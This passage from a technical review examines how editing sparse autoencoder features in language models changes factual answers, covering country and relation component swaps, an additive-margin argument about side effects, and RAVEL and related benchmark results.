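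To find groups of features, they ran a prompt such as "The capital city of China is", preceded by three completed examples about other countries. At every layer, they kept the features that were among the five most active on any token. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the tokens had a correlation above 0.9. After removing features that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text, they treated each connected set of the remaining features as a component.

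Each prompt produced several components, and Deng and colleagues chose the ones for countries and relations by hand, mostly by ablating them and looking at the new answers. Without the China component, the model answered the question about China's capital with "Madrid" (39%), "Warsaw" (10%) or "Rome" (9.5%), which are capitals of other countries. Without the capital component, its most likely next words were "the", "China" and "Beijing", none above 12%.

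Feature labels would have been a poor guide here, because none of the components from prompts about Spain contained a feature whose Neuronpedia description mentioned Spain.

To swap one component for another, Deng and colleagues set the first component's features to zero and raised the second's. They raised country features by 10%, and relation features by 40%, of each feature's highest activation on the prompts used to find the components. These increases are much smaller than the one Templeton and colleagues used for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, perhaps because a swap changes many related features together across many layers. Deng and colleagues also left out the SAE's error term at every layer.

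They tested the swaps on reworded questions without examples. The columns give the kind of answer the swap was meant to produce.

| Components swapped | Capital | Currency | Language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 98% | 93% | 96% | 96% |
| Relation | 100% | 85% | 95% | 93% |
| Country and relation | 100% | 77% | 93% | 90% |

For example, exchanging the capital component for the language component on the question about China's capital produced "Mandarin" (35%) and "Chinese" (28%). Exchanging China for Nigeria as well produced "English" (75%), which is Nigeria's official language. Swapping China's capital for Nigeria's currency worked less well. The most likely next token was "Nigeria" at 43%, and the correct answer, "Naira", was second at 30%.

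These rates are probably somewhat too high, because Deng and colleagues chose the strengths that gave the highest success on the same questions, and because some countries share answers. The scoring accepts the euro for France, Germany and Spain, and English for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, so 12 of the 270 country swaps would count as successes even if the intervention did nothing. Shared answers can't explain the 98% for capitals, since no two countries on the list share a capital. Results for the larger Gemma 2 9B were similar, with averages of 93%, 97% and 92%.

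Deng and colleagues also tried using only the most influential feature from each component. This succeeded on 83% of country swaps, 83% of relation swaps and 75% of combined swaps. One SAE feature per component is usually enough, although using the whole component is more reliable.

The method worked less well on other material. In translations of English words into Spanish, French or German, swapping the word succeeded 75% of the time and swapping the language 98%. For changes to verbs, such as forming the past tense, swapping the verb succeeded 48% of the time and swapping the kind of change only 23%. The type of dictionary also mattered, as swapping the language of a translation succeeded only about 27% of the time with transcoders. On some prompts, Deng and colleagues could ablate nearly all of the most active transcoder features without changing the output, and they think the error term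 held part of the relevant information.

### Asking several questions under one swap

Deng and colleagues' experiment is the only one of the three that asked different questions about an entity under the same swap. With China's component at zero and Nigeria's raised, all three answers changed:

| Question | Usual answer | Most likely answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of China | Beijing | Abuja, 87% |
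| Currency of China | Yuan | Naira, 75% |
| Main language of China | Mandarin or Chinese | English, 71% |

The model answered each question as if it were about Nigeria, rather than changing only China's capital to Abuja. This is partly because Deng and colleagues defined a country's component as the features common to its capital, currency and language prompts. But their method also found no separate component for China's capital. Even before they took the overlap, the top China components from the capital and currency prompts were identical.

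Birardi and Paulo's longer continuations are consistent with this. When they replaced Holden Caulfield with Katniss Everdeen, the model named *The Hunger Games* and gave the first name of its author, Suzanne Collins. When they replaced Nike with Tesla, it produced both "Elon" and "Tesla". Neither case is an independent test, because the swaps directly activated features for the book and the company.

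A swap from France to Italy would therefore probably give "Rome" for the capital and "Italian" for the official language. If the edit were meant to change only the capital, it would pass the first test, which is to change the target answer, but fail the test of leaving other relations unchanged. None of these experiments tried to change one answer while keeping the others fixed, and Deng and colleagues measured side effects only for ablation.

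The relation components don't solve this problem. They determine whether the model responds with a capital, a currency or a language, so changing one changes which question the model answers. A program could get the desired pattern by switching on the Italy swap only for questions about the capital of France, but then the program would contain the edited fact, and the model's features for France and Italy would be unchanged.

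## Why changing a concept feature changes more than one fact

Replacing China's features with Nigeria's changed all three of the model's answers about the capital, the currency and the language. A model would behave this way if it had one set of features for countries and another for relations, and combined the two to answer each question. This requires far fewer features than having one per fact, but each feature contributes to many facts.

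### 10,000 facts from 250 features

Suppose a model can answer the same 50 questions about each of 200 countries, such as what its capital, currency and official language are. A dictionary with one feature for each fact would need 200 × 50 = 10,000 features. A dictionary with one feature for each country and one for each relation would need only 200 + 50 = 250, and each question would activate two of them.

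The facts form a grid with a row for each country and a column for each relation. Changing the France feature affects a whole row, and changing the capital feature affects a whole column.

| Feature changed | Facts affected | Facts affected besides the capital of France |
|---|---|---|
| France | 50 | 49 |
| Capital | 200 | 199 |
| France and capital | 249 | 248 |
| A feature for the capital of France only | 1 | 0 |

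Editing the entity feature changes fewer other facts than editing the category feature, but the entity feature is still 50 times too broad. A dictionary is also more likely to contain a feature for the entity than one for the single fact, because the fact comes up less often.

In the course project *sparse autoencoder feature ablation for unlearning*, ablating one Harry Potter feature in the last layer of Gemma-2-2B made the model significantly worse on prompts about Harry Potter. The project aimed to remove the whole subject, so the feature's breadth helped, but it would be a problem for someone who wanted to change only the name of Harry's owl.

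The counting argument shows that a model needs fewer features if it has separate ones for countries and relations. It doesn't show that models use such features, or explain how two broad features could lead to one specific answer.

### How two broad contributions select one answer

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found a mechanism of this kind in Pythia-2.8B, an open language model. They studied attention heads and MLPs, not SAE features. Some heads read the subject and promote things associated with it. Others read the relation and promote many possible answers to that kind of question. The correct answer gets support from both, as in this example with invented scores:

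| Possible answer | Score from "Germany" | Score from "has capital city" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| BMW | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Rome | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The subject heads promote their attributes even when the question is about something else. Given the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them promoted "basketball". Another promoted several facts about a country at once, including its currency and cities. The relation heads for capitals promoted much the same cities whichever country was in the prompt. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the activity of the top relation heads with activity from other prompts, the model's performance did not fall on average.

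The separation was incomplete. Some heads drew on both the subject and the relation. Information about the subject had often already reached the relation's tokens, so the contribution from those tokens also favoured the correct answer. Preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. The prompts were few and written by hand.

If SAE features work in the same way, an intervention's effect on each fact would be roughly the sum of a contribution from the fact's row and one from its column.

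### Why an additive change can't affect one fact alone

The following argument is this report's own illustration, not a published result. Define a fact's margin as the score of the correct answer minus the score of its closest rival. The model answers correctly as long as the margin is positive. Now suppose that an intervention is always on, and that it shifts the margin for subject *i* and relation *j* by

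$$s_{ij} = a_i + b_j.$$

The number $a_i$ depends only on the subject and $b_j$ only on the relation. For France and Germany, and for capital and language, the four shifts satisfy

$$s_{\text{France, capital}} = s_{\text{France, language}} + s_{\text{Germany, capital}} - s_{\text{Germany, language}}.$$

To check this, write out the right-hand side:

$$(a_{\text{France}} + b_{\text{language}}) + (a_{\text{Germany}} + b_{\text{capital}}) - (a_{\text{Germany}} + b_{\text{language}}) = a_{\text{France}} + b_{\text{capital}}.$$

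If the intervention leaves the other three margins unchanged, the right-hand side is zero, so the shift for the capital of France is also zero. The same holds with any other country in place of Germany and any other relation in place of language. An additive intervention therefore cannot shift only one cell of the grid.

The equation also sets a minimum size for the side effects. If the margin for the capital of France falls by 6, the sizes of the other three shifts must add up to at least 6, so at least one of those margins must move by 2 or more. Using more features doesn't lower this minimum if each one affects a whole row or column.

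### How a single answer can still change

An edit can shift many margins and still change only one answer, because an answer changes only when its margin falls below zero. Suppose every fact has a margin of 5, and an edit lowers the margin by 3 for facts about France and by 3 for facts about capitals. The capital of France is in both groups, so its margin falls by 6 to -1 and the answer changes. The other affected facts still have a margin of 2, so their answers stay the same.

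| Facts | Number | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | 1 | 5 | −1 |
| Other facts about France | 49 | 5 | 2 |
| Capitals of other countries | 199 | 5 | 2 |
| Everything else | 9,751 | 5 | 5 |

Only the capital of France changes. Any pair of equal shifts between 2.5 and 5 would have the same result. The edit would also pass a specificity test that checks only whether the correct answer is still more probable than its rival.

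The 248 neighbouring facts are weaker than before, though. If these are the scores the model converts into probabilities, and only two answers compete, a margin of 5 gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.7%, while a margin of 2 gives it 12%. The edit would seem clean if the model always output its most likely answer, but if it sampled answers according to their probabilities, it would get these facts wrong about one time in eight. A small change in a question's wording could also reverse a margin of 2.

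As with the swaps between US states, losing "Paris" also doesn't guarantee that the new answer will be "Rome".

Real margins are unlikely to be equal. The next table shows the same intervention with unequal margins, again using invented numbers. The margin is smaller for the euro as France's currency, perhaps because older texts mention the franc, and smaller still for the capital of Kazakhstan.

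| Country | Capital | Language | Currency |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 5 → **−1** | 6 → 3 | 2 → **−1** |
| Germany | 5 → 2 | 6 → 6 | 4 → 4 |
| Kazakhstan | 1 → **−2** | 4 → 4 | 3 → 3 |

Three answers change instead of one, and smaller shifts don't solve the problem. The shift for France must stay below 2 to leave the euro answer unchanged, and the shift for capitals must stay below 1 to leave Kazakhstan's capital unchanged. Together they would lower the margin for Paris by less than 3, but it has to fall by more than 5. In general, a pair of shifts can change one fact alone only if that fact's margin is smaller than the sum of the smallest other margin in its row and the smallest other margin in its column.

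With 199 other capitals in the column, the weakest margin could easily be close to zero. Famous facts probably have some of the widest margins, so the capital of France would be harder to isolate than the capital of a country rarely mentioned in the training text. An editor could protect Kazakhstan's capital by raising all the margins for Kazakhstan, but that would change another 49 facts. The editor would also first have to find out which facts needed protection.

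### How closely real features follow the additive model

The argument depends on the effects of features being additive. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how well the effects of SAE features add up. For each prompt, they removed random subsets of the 16 most active features and recorded how the language model's behaviour changed. They then fitted an additive model, which predicts the change by summing a separate effect for each feature. The residual is the additive model's error on new subsets, as a share of the total variation.

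On many of the behaviours, the residual was small. But in all three of their main models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B), it was larger for factual prompts from CounterFact than for copying or subject-verb agreement. Facts therefore involve more interaction between features than these simpler tasks. Ma and colleagues also added a term for each pair of features. If *g* is the measured behaviour, the extra effect of keeping features 1 and 2 together is

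$$g(\text{both}) - g(\text{only 1}) - g(\text{only 2}) + g(\text{neither}).$$

This is zero if the two effects simply add. It has the same form as the equation for France and Germany, with two plus signs and two minus signs once all the terms are on one side. Adding the pair terms improved the model's ranking of new subsets in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, and raised the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996.

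Steering was much less additive. Ma and colleagues tried combinations of 16 published steering directions in Llama-3.1 8B on 1,400 exam questions. Adding up the individual effects left a residual of 0.64, and including pairs reduced it to 0.39. The effect of raising several features at once may therefore not be the sum of their individual effects.

These experiments varied the features on a fixed prompt, whereas the grid argument is about applying one intervention to many prompts. Even with a low residual on each prompt, the France feature could have a large effect on the question about the capital and a small one on the question about the language.

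### Features for a combination

An intervention that shifts only one cell of the grid needs something that responds to France and capital together, and a single feature can do this. Suppose the feature's encoder adds 1 to its input for France and 1 for capital, and the feature fires by the amount its input exceeds 1.5. Either concept alone gives an input of 1, so the feature stays at zero. Both together give 2, so it fires at 0.5. If this feature promoted "Paris", changing it would affect only the target cell.

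Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoder features for two-word phrases show that dictionaries can contain such narrow combinations. However, covering the whole grid would take 10,000 of them, and a dictionary might have one for the capital of France but none for the capital of Kazakhstan.

*PolySAE* (2026) puts the combinations in the decoder instead. It can add terms for features that are active together, so it does not need a separate feature for every pair. The published examples combine parts of names and of words, such as a suffix with the meaning of the word it attaches to. A term for "France" and "capital" would be a natural place to edit the fact, but none of the examples is a fact about a country.

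### Interventions with a condition

An editor can also leave the features broad and make the intervention conditional, lowering the score of "Paris" only when the France feature and the capital feature are both active. This changes the score by −6 in one cell and by zero in all the others, which no sum $a_i + b_j$ can produce.

Researchers have built conditional interventions for other purposes. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) introduces Dynamic SAE Guardrails, a method for making a model stop using some body of knowledge. The method selects features causally linked to that knowledge, and a classifier determines for each input whether to intervene on them. The paper reports that this improves unlearning significantly, whereas earlier SAE methods usually did worse than retraining because their interventions were imprecise. *SteerAct* (2026) applies conditional intervention to a model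 that controls a robot. It picks one SAE feature by comparing successful and failed attempts at a task, then uses the history of the model's activations to determine whether to steer and how strongly while the robot is working.

Neither method targets a single fact, and a condition that limits the edit to one fact would be hard to get right. The prompt "The language spoken in the capital of France is" activates both the France and capital features, although its answer should stay the same. "The French parliament sits in the city of" asks for almost the same information as the original question but may not activate the capital feature. The condition also fails wherever a narrower feature has absorbed one of the two. A more precise condition requires more features or a trained classifier, which must also be tested.

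### When a feature's effect doesn't match its label

The France feature described so far both fires on France and affects facts about France. In practice, what a feature fires on can differ from what it affects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' feature for business competition, for example, promoted the concept of war. Some other features affect much more than the concept in their label.

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), strongly suppressing any one of three features ruined the model's explanation of an engine, although none of the three was about engines. Suppressing them in pairs at half that strength also ruined the explanation, but mostly left recipes and tyre-changing instructions readable. The engine explanation may be more fragile than the other texts, so the result reflects the strength of the intervention as well as the meaning of the features.

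A strong statistical link between a feature and an answer can mislead too. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) selected the ten features per task most strongly linked to the probability of the answer, then steered them. The link was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effect of steering. The link and the effect had opposite signs in 21% to 50% of the pairs tested, depending on the setting, so raising a feature that usually accompanies the right answer could make that answer less likely.

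Some of these problems are predictable. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) found that measurements that take little compute, such as a feature's direction and which other features tend to fire with it, help predict how contained its effects will be. They predict this better than the feature's frequency or strength alone. Such a prediction could help an editor choose between features, but it would not show which other facts change.

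### One feature, different effects on different prompts

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of this gap, *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They removed one SAE feature at a time from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed, using up to 64 prompts where that feature was active. They compared the SAE's reconstruction with and without the feature, so that reconstruction error would not affect the results.

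Let $v_c$ be the direction of this change on prompt *c*, scaled to length 1. Over *n* prompts, the average agreement is

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{c \neq c'} v_c \cdot v_{c'}.$$

The value is 1 if removing the feature always changes the scores in the same direction, and close to 0 if the changes have nothing in common. The changes can still follow a simple pattern when the value is low, so Hoang and colleagues checked whether they lay along a line in opposite directions, fell into a few clusters, or stayed within a small number of dimensions.

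They distinguish value-like features from pointer-like features. A value-like feature carries the same information in every prompt, as a feature for Paris might. A pointer-like feature supports an operation whose content comes from the prompt, such as copying an earlier word. The value-like features they used were selected by an automatic search for features that change which country a model assigns to a city. The table covers those that were active on at least eight usable prompts.

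| Type of SAE | Features | One consistent direction | A few dimensions | Diffuse or no clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 (0.1%) | 14.0% | 85.8% |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 (1.2%) | 36.3% | 61.5% |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 (0.3%) | 30.3% | 69.2% |

Almost none of the features had the same effect on every prompt. Removing a feature always subtracts the same direction at layer 12, but the later layers turn that into different changes in the output. Hoang and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which removing a feature for France might make "Japan" more likely, shift the model towards "Spanish", or only alter the grammar, depending on the wording of the prompt.

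Pointer-like features were even less consistent. Across four tasks and three SAEs, Hoang and colleagues made 239 selections of features that were active on nearly all prompts of a task. Only three had one consistent direction, and three stayed within a few dimensions. Still, in a task that required the model to learn arbitrary labels for groups of words from the prompt, removing nine such TopK features together cut its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine similarly active features chosen at random left it at 93.6% on average.

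A capital feature could belong to either group. If it promotes the same list of cities every time, as the relation heads in Pythia did, its effect should be stable. If it helps the model look up the capital of whichever country the prompt mentions, its effect would change with the country.

In the grid, removing the France feature doesn't shift the whole row by a single amount $a_{\text{France}}$. It might lower the margin by 3 for the capital and by 1 for the language. This unevenness could help an editor who found a feature that mainly affects the capital. But the editor couldn't tell this from the feature's label and would have to measure the effect on each fact separately.

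These results are limited to one layer of one small model, and between 40% and 59% of the value-like features were active on too few prompts to analyse. A feature can also have a consistent effect without having a narrow one. For example, a feature that lowered the score of every capital on every prompt would be perfectly consistent but useless for changing the score of just one capital.

### Suppressing French without removing it

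Changing a feature can also affect only part of how a model handles the texts that feature fires on. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tested this with language-specific features in Gemma 3. Ablating a single French feature suppressed the model's production of French but left intact its comprehension of French and its results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The paper concludes that interventions on SAE features bias a model's output without changing its knowledge.

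The result fits that conclusion, but it could also occur if several features contribute to the model's understanding of French, so that removing one makes no difference. In that case, ablating all of them together might impair comprehension too. The experiment shows that one feature's effect was shallow. Showing that this holds for SAE interventions in general would require tests with larger groups of features.

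*Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) also shows that a single feature can control the output language. Changing one SAE feature at one layer of Gemma models switched the output to Chinese, Japanese, Spanish or French with up to 90% success.

Not every signal about language has a feature that an editor can use. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) copied the activation at the last token of one translation prompt into another in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. When the first prompt asked for English, copying its activation at around layers 15 and 16 often switched the output to English. Adding a single average direction worked about as well, but no set of SAE features reproduced the effect. In later layers, SAE features clearly distinguished related target languages, but changing the last token's activation there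 did not change the output language. A feature can therefore carry information at a place where editing it has no effect.

Editing the fact that Paris is the capital of France could be shallow in the same way as suppressing French. Suppose lowering one feature stops the model from completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The model might still answer "the Seine" when someone asks which river flows through the French capital, because it can use the old fact without outputting the city's name.

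## Tests of changing one attribute and sparing the others

The country swaps by Deng and colleagues changed several attributes at once. To test whether edits to SAE features can be narrower, several groups have asked one question whose answer should change and others whose answers should stay the same. Most of these tests concern cities or names, and one concerns whole categories of text.

### The RAVEL benchmark

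Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *RAVEL*, a dataset for comparing methods of separating one attribute from another. It covers 3,552 cities, each with a country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. It also covers Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Huang and colleagues generally kept only the questions that the model under study answered correctly.

A researcher who has chosen features that seem to represent a city's country can patch their activations from a prompt about Tokyo into a run on a prompt about Paris. Huang and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. Unlike clamping a feature to ten times its maximum activation, it gives features only values that they take on real text.

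| Prompt | Usual answer | Answer wanted after copying the country features from Tokyo |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in the country of | France | Japan |
| Paris is in the continent of | Europe | Europe |
| People in Paris speak | French | French |

Let $A$ be the attribute to change, $A_E$ its value for the original entity (Paris) and $A_{E'}$ its value for the other entity (Tokyo). If $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer after the intervention, the scores are

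$$\text{Cause} = \Pr[\hat{y} = A_{E'}], \qquad \text{Iso} = \underset{A^* \neq A}{\text{mean}}\ \Pr[\hat{y} = A^*_E], \qquad \text{Score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}).$$

Cause is the share of questions about the target attribute that get the new answer. Iso, short for isolation, is the share of questions about other attributes that keep the old answer. An intervention that does nothing has a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1, so its average is 0.5. Replacing everything about Paris with Tokyo gives a cause score of 1 and an isolation score of 0, which also average 0.5. Both averages are higher if many pairs of entities share an attribute, because the old and new answers are then the same. An edit can therefore average 0.6 or 0.7 without separating the target attribute from the others.

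The result also depends on how the researcher chooses the features. Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the SAE's features and kept the features with large weights. Later studies learn a mask instead. Each feature *i* gets an adjustable number $m_i$, and its activation during the intervention is

$$f_i = \left(1 - \sigma(m_i/T)\right) f_i^{\text{Paris}} + \sigma(m_i/T)\, f_i^{\text{Tokyo}},$$

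where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the $m_i$ so that the model gives the wanted answers, while the temperature *T* gradually falls. With $m_i = 2$ and $T = 10$, the feature is a mixture with 55% of Tokyo's value. At $T = 0.1$ the share is almost exactly 100%. By the end of training the mask either copies a feature or leaves it alone.

### Country and continent in GPT-2 small

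Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) ran the earliest detailed test of public SAEs in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*. They used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, and tried to change a city's country without changing its continent, and the reverse. Even with five completed examples in the prompt, the model gave both the correct country and the correct continent for only 40 cities with single-token names. Pairing these cities gave 1,600 interventions for each kind of change, and 20% of the 3,200 total were for testing.

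The comparison covered four SAEs on the residual stream: a TopK SAE from OpenAI, a standard SAE from Joseph Bloom, and two from Apollo Research. Apollo trained its SAEs "end to end", meaning the loss also penalises changes in the language model's output. The loss for the second Apollo SAE also penalises changes to activations in later layers.

Chaudhary and Geiger used the residual stream's own entries, which they call neurons, as the baseline. Their upper reference was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns new axes for the activation. DAS multiplies the activation vector *h* by a rotation matrix *R*, replaces some entries of *Rh* with those from the Tokyo run, and rotates the result back before the model's computation continues. Training adjusts *R* and the mask that selects the entries until the country changes and the continent does not. DAS has no reconstruction error because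 a rotation loses no information, but unlike an SAE, it needs labelled examples of the attributes it is meant to separate.

The table shows the results, in percent, for changing the country.

| Units | Layer 1: country changed | Layer 1: continent kept | Layer 1: score | Layer 5: country changed | Layer 5: continent kept | Layer 5: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 98 | 91 | 94 |
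| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 | 97 | 49 | 73 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 | 88 | 53 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 | 79 | 48 | 64 |
| Apollo SAE, end to end | 84 | 24 | 54 | 66 | 22 | 44 |
| Apollo SAE, with later layers | 86 | 33 | 59 | 66 | 22 | 44 |

Scores for changing the continent instead were within five points of these. Across the layers, the OpenAI SAE roughly matched the neurons, and the other three SAEs scored lower. DAS stayed near 95% for the first seven layers and then declined, because by that depth the model is moving information about the city to later tokens.

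The DAS result shows that GPT-2 small has separate directions for country and continent, but the SAEs did not isolate them. Because a country implies a continent, GPT-2 might have computed the continent from the country, and then no method could have changed one alone. The separate directions rule this out as the main problem.

The neuron baseline is also weaker than its score of 71 suggests. Its mask for changing the country at layer 1 copied 89% of the vector's entries, which amounts to replacing most of the vector for Paris with the one for Tokyo. The continent stayed correct in 46% of cases, probably largely because many pairs of cities are on the same continent. The mask for changing the continent copied only 12% of the entries, and the continent came out right 48% of the time. The OpenAI SAE's mask for changing the country copied about 70% of the active features, so its score of 73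 may reflect very little separation between country and continent.

### Knowledge lost before any edit

An SAE can also do badly because its reconstruction damages the activation. To measure this, Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the city's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, without changing any features, and asked the same questions. Each cell gives the percentage of correct countries, then the percentage of correct continents.

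| SAE | Layer 1 | Layer 5 | Layer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 95 / 95 | 88 / 90 | 91 / 96 |
| Bloom | 56 / 47 | 77 / 86 | 67 / 51 |
| Apollo, end to end | 67 / 35 | 84 / 76 | 95 / 95 |
| Apollo, with later layers | 1 / 0 | 83 / 61 | 88 / 91 |

The OpenAI SAE did worst at layer 7, where it scored 79% on countries and 70% on continents. The Bloom SAE fell to 23% on countries and 3% on continents at layer 10. Every available SAE scored 100% at the last layer, but only because there is no later layer to use the city's activation.

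These figures help show whether reconstruction error caused a failure. At layer 1, the OpenAI SAE's reconstruction kept 95% of continents, but the continent survived only 51% of the edits that changed the country. Reconstruction error explains little of that loss, so the cause must be the features or the choice among them. The Bloom SAE's reconstruction kept only about half of the facts at that layer, so its low score is weak evidence that its features are too broad. It is hard to explain why 86% of the edits with the Apollo SAE produced the right new country when its reconstruction preserved only 1% of countries.

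### The same test on newer SAEs

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included RAVEL among eight tests for comparing SAE designs. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features.

Their version covers the country, continent and language of cities, and the country of birth, field and gender of Nobel laureates. It uses the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model is most accurate. They trained each mask on 7,000 examples and kept another 3,000 for testing. Half of the training examples reward changing the target attribute, and the other half reward keeping the other attributes the same. The intervention changes only the last token of the name.

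They also left out the SAE's error term, although they add it back in some other tests. Adding it often lowered the score by about 0.02, possibly because the term still carries some of the old entity's information, which works against the edit. DAS and a mask trained together scored 0.87, the upper reference for Gemma-2-2B.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best RAVEL scores of the seven designs when between about 40 and 200 features were active per token. The original ReLU design did worse than all the others. Matryoshka SAEs were also the only design that improved on the separation tests as a group as the dictionary grew, while most others got worse. Karvonen and colleagues suspect feature splitting causes the decline, since a larger dictionary can spread one attribute across many narrow features.

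RAVEL scores also rose when more features were active. They were unexpectedly high with more than 400 active per token, well outside the usual range of 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an SAE with very few active features has to combine several concepts in each feature. Sparsity may therefore make features worse for editing, even though it makes them easier to read. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, if an SAE can use only one feature for a blue square, editing that feature can't change the colour alone.

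### Results from 2026, and SAEs with random parts

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports the two halves of the score separately. It trained SAEs on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, after rescaling them so that every direction varied equally. One setting averaged 0.717 over five training runs, with 0.698 for cause and 0.736 for isolation. An edit with those scores fails to produce the new answer about three times in ten and changes another attribute about one time in four.

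Reducing absorption does not necessarily improve RAVEL scores. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) adds a training penalty that reduces both absorption and feature splitting in BatchTopK SAEs, but the SAEs scored about the same on RAVEL with the penalty as without it. This may be because the mask can select any number of features. If a Paris feature has absorbed part of what a broader feature should represent, the mask can select both.

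A more serious concern is that an SAE may score well without having learned anything about countries or languages. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs in which some parts stayed random or close to their random starting values. In one version, every feature kept its initial random decoder direction. In another, the encoder vectors stayed random, and only the thresholds and the decoder could learn. A third version let the decoder directions move only slightly. On RAVEL, these SAEs scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

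The dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 features, 32 times as many as the activation has dimensions. With that many directions available, a mask trained on thousands of labelled examples can probably produce a useful edit even when no single feature means anything. If so, RAVEL measures the mask at least as much as the dictionary. The result means that a score near 0.72 is no evidence that an SAE has a feature for "country", but it does not show that trained features are meaningless.

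### Changing a name or its position in a sentence

A test that allows only two features to change leaves much less room for this. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". The three attributes of each prompt are the recipient's name, the name that appears twice, and which of the two comes first. Earlier research had identified the attention heads that use these attributes, so Makelov and colleagues knew where to intervene. Because the attributes come from the prompt rather than the model's memory, the test checks whether one attribute can be changed without changing the others, but not whether a known fact can be changed.

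For comparison, they built a supervised dictionary, whose features come from labelled prompts. The feature for Mary as recipient is

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{recipient is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a],$$

the average activation over prompts where Mary is the recipient, minus the average over all prompts. Changing Mary to Alice means adding $u_{\text{Alice}} - u_{\text{Mary}}$ to the activation. Makelov and colleagues counted the edit as accurate if the model's next token matched the one it gave when they patched in the activation from a real prompt about Alice.

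For SAEs, they removed one feature and added another, choosing the pair that brought the activation closest to that of the real prompt. Even one exchange can overwrite too much. With 216 possible names, an SAE could in principle have a separate feature for each of roughly 100,000 combinations of the three attributes. Exchanging one such feature for another would change the recipient perfectly, but it would replace the whole activation and separate nothing. To detect this, they measured what share of the reconstruction each removed feature accounted for:

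$$w_i = \frac{(f_i d_i) \cdot (\hat{a} - b^{dec})}{\|\hat{a} - b^{dec}\|^2}.$$

The shares of all the active features add up to 1. A feature for one complete combination would have a share of 1, while a feature for one of three equally strong attributes would have about a third.

Standard SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary, but TopK SAEs came close to it, and so did gated SAEs, which use a separate step to decide which features are active. Makelov and colleagues had trained the TopK and gated SAEs only on activations from this kind of sentence, which gave them an advantage. Standard SAEs trained on general text did even worse than standard SAEs trained on the task. The SAEs were also less competitive with the supervised dictionary when Makelov and colleagues selected features by how well they matched a named attribute instead of by their effect on the activation.

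An SAE with a frozen random decoder did significantly worse here, unlike in the RAVEL test. The two studies differ in model, task and type of SAE, but a plausible explanation is the number of features an edit may change. A mask can combine many random directions to approximate an edit, but a single exchange only works if some features already point in roughly the right directions.

A smaller experiment is closer to editing one attribute of an entity. It gave a story model with 33 million parameters a text in which a child loved a certain animal and a certain sport, followed by the words "really loved both". Editing the supervised features changed the animal and mostly spared the sport. After the edit, the new animal outscored the five alternatives 73% of the time, and the right sport still scored highest 83% of the time, compared with 86% before. Exchanging up to eight features of SAEs trained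 on general stories also left the sport nearly unchanged, but it changed the animal less effectively.

### One attribute split over many features

Makelov and colleagues also found that SAEs can split one attribute across many features, so an editor may not find the feature they need. Two features would be enough to represent which name comes first, since that attribute has only two values, but their SAEs often used ten or more. Each feature fired on a small set of prompts, with little overlap between sets, and the sets had no obvious meaning.

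They call this over-splitting. It differs from the splitting of a San Francisco feature into features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, where a person can say what each narrower feature represents. SAEs from different training runs and datasets learned similar pieces more often than by chance, so randomness in training does not fully explain over-splitting. They showed in a simplified model with two clusters of activations that an SAE with enough features can reach a lower loss by splitting the clusters than by using one feature for each, even with unlimited training data and at any strength of sparsity penalty. Clamping one such piece would affect the attribute on only a small and arbitrary set of prompts.

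An attribute can also influence the model's answer but lack features of its own because a stronger attribute is present. In one attention head, both the recipient's name and the repeated name affected the output, but the recipient's name had slightly longer vectors. With the best settings, the SAEs had a reasonably accurate feature for 85% of recipient names but only 10% of repeated names. When Makelov and colleagues shortened the recipient vectors, more features for repeated names appeared. This fits the earlier formula, in which features for longer components reduce the loss more.

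### Suppressing only part of a feature's range

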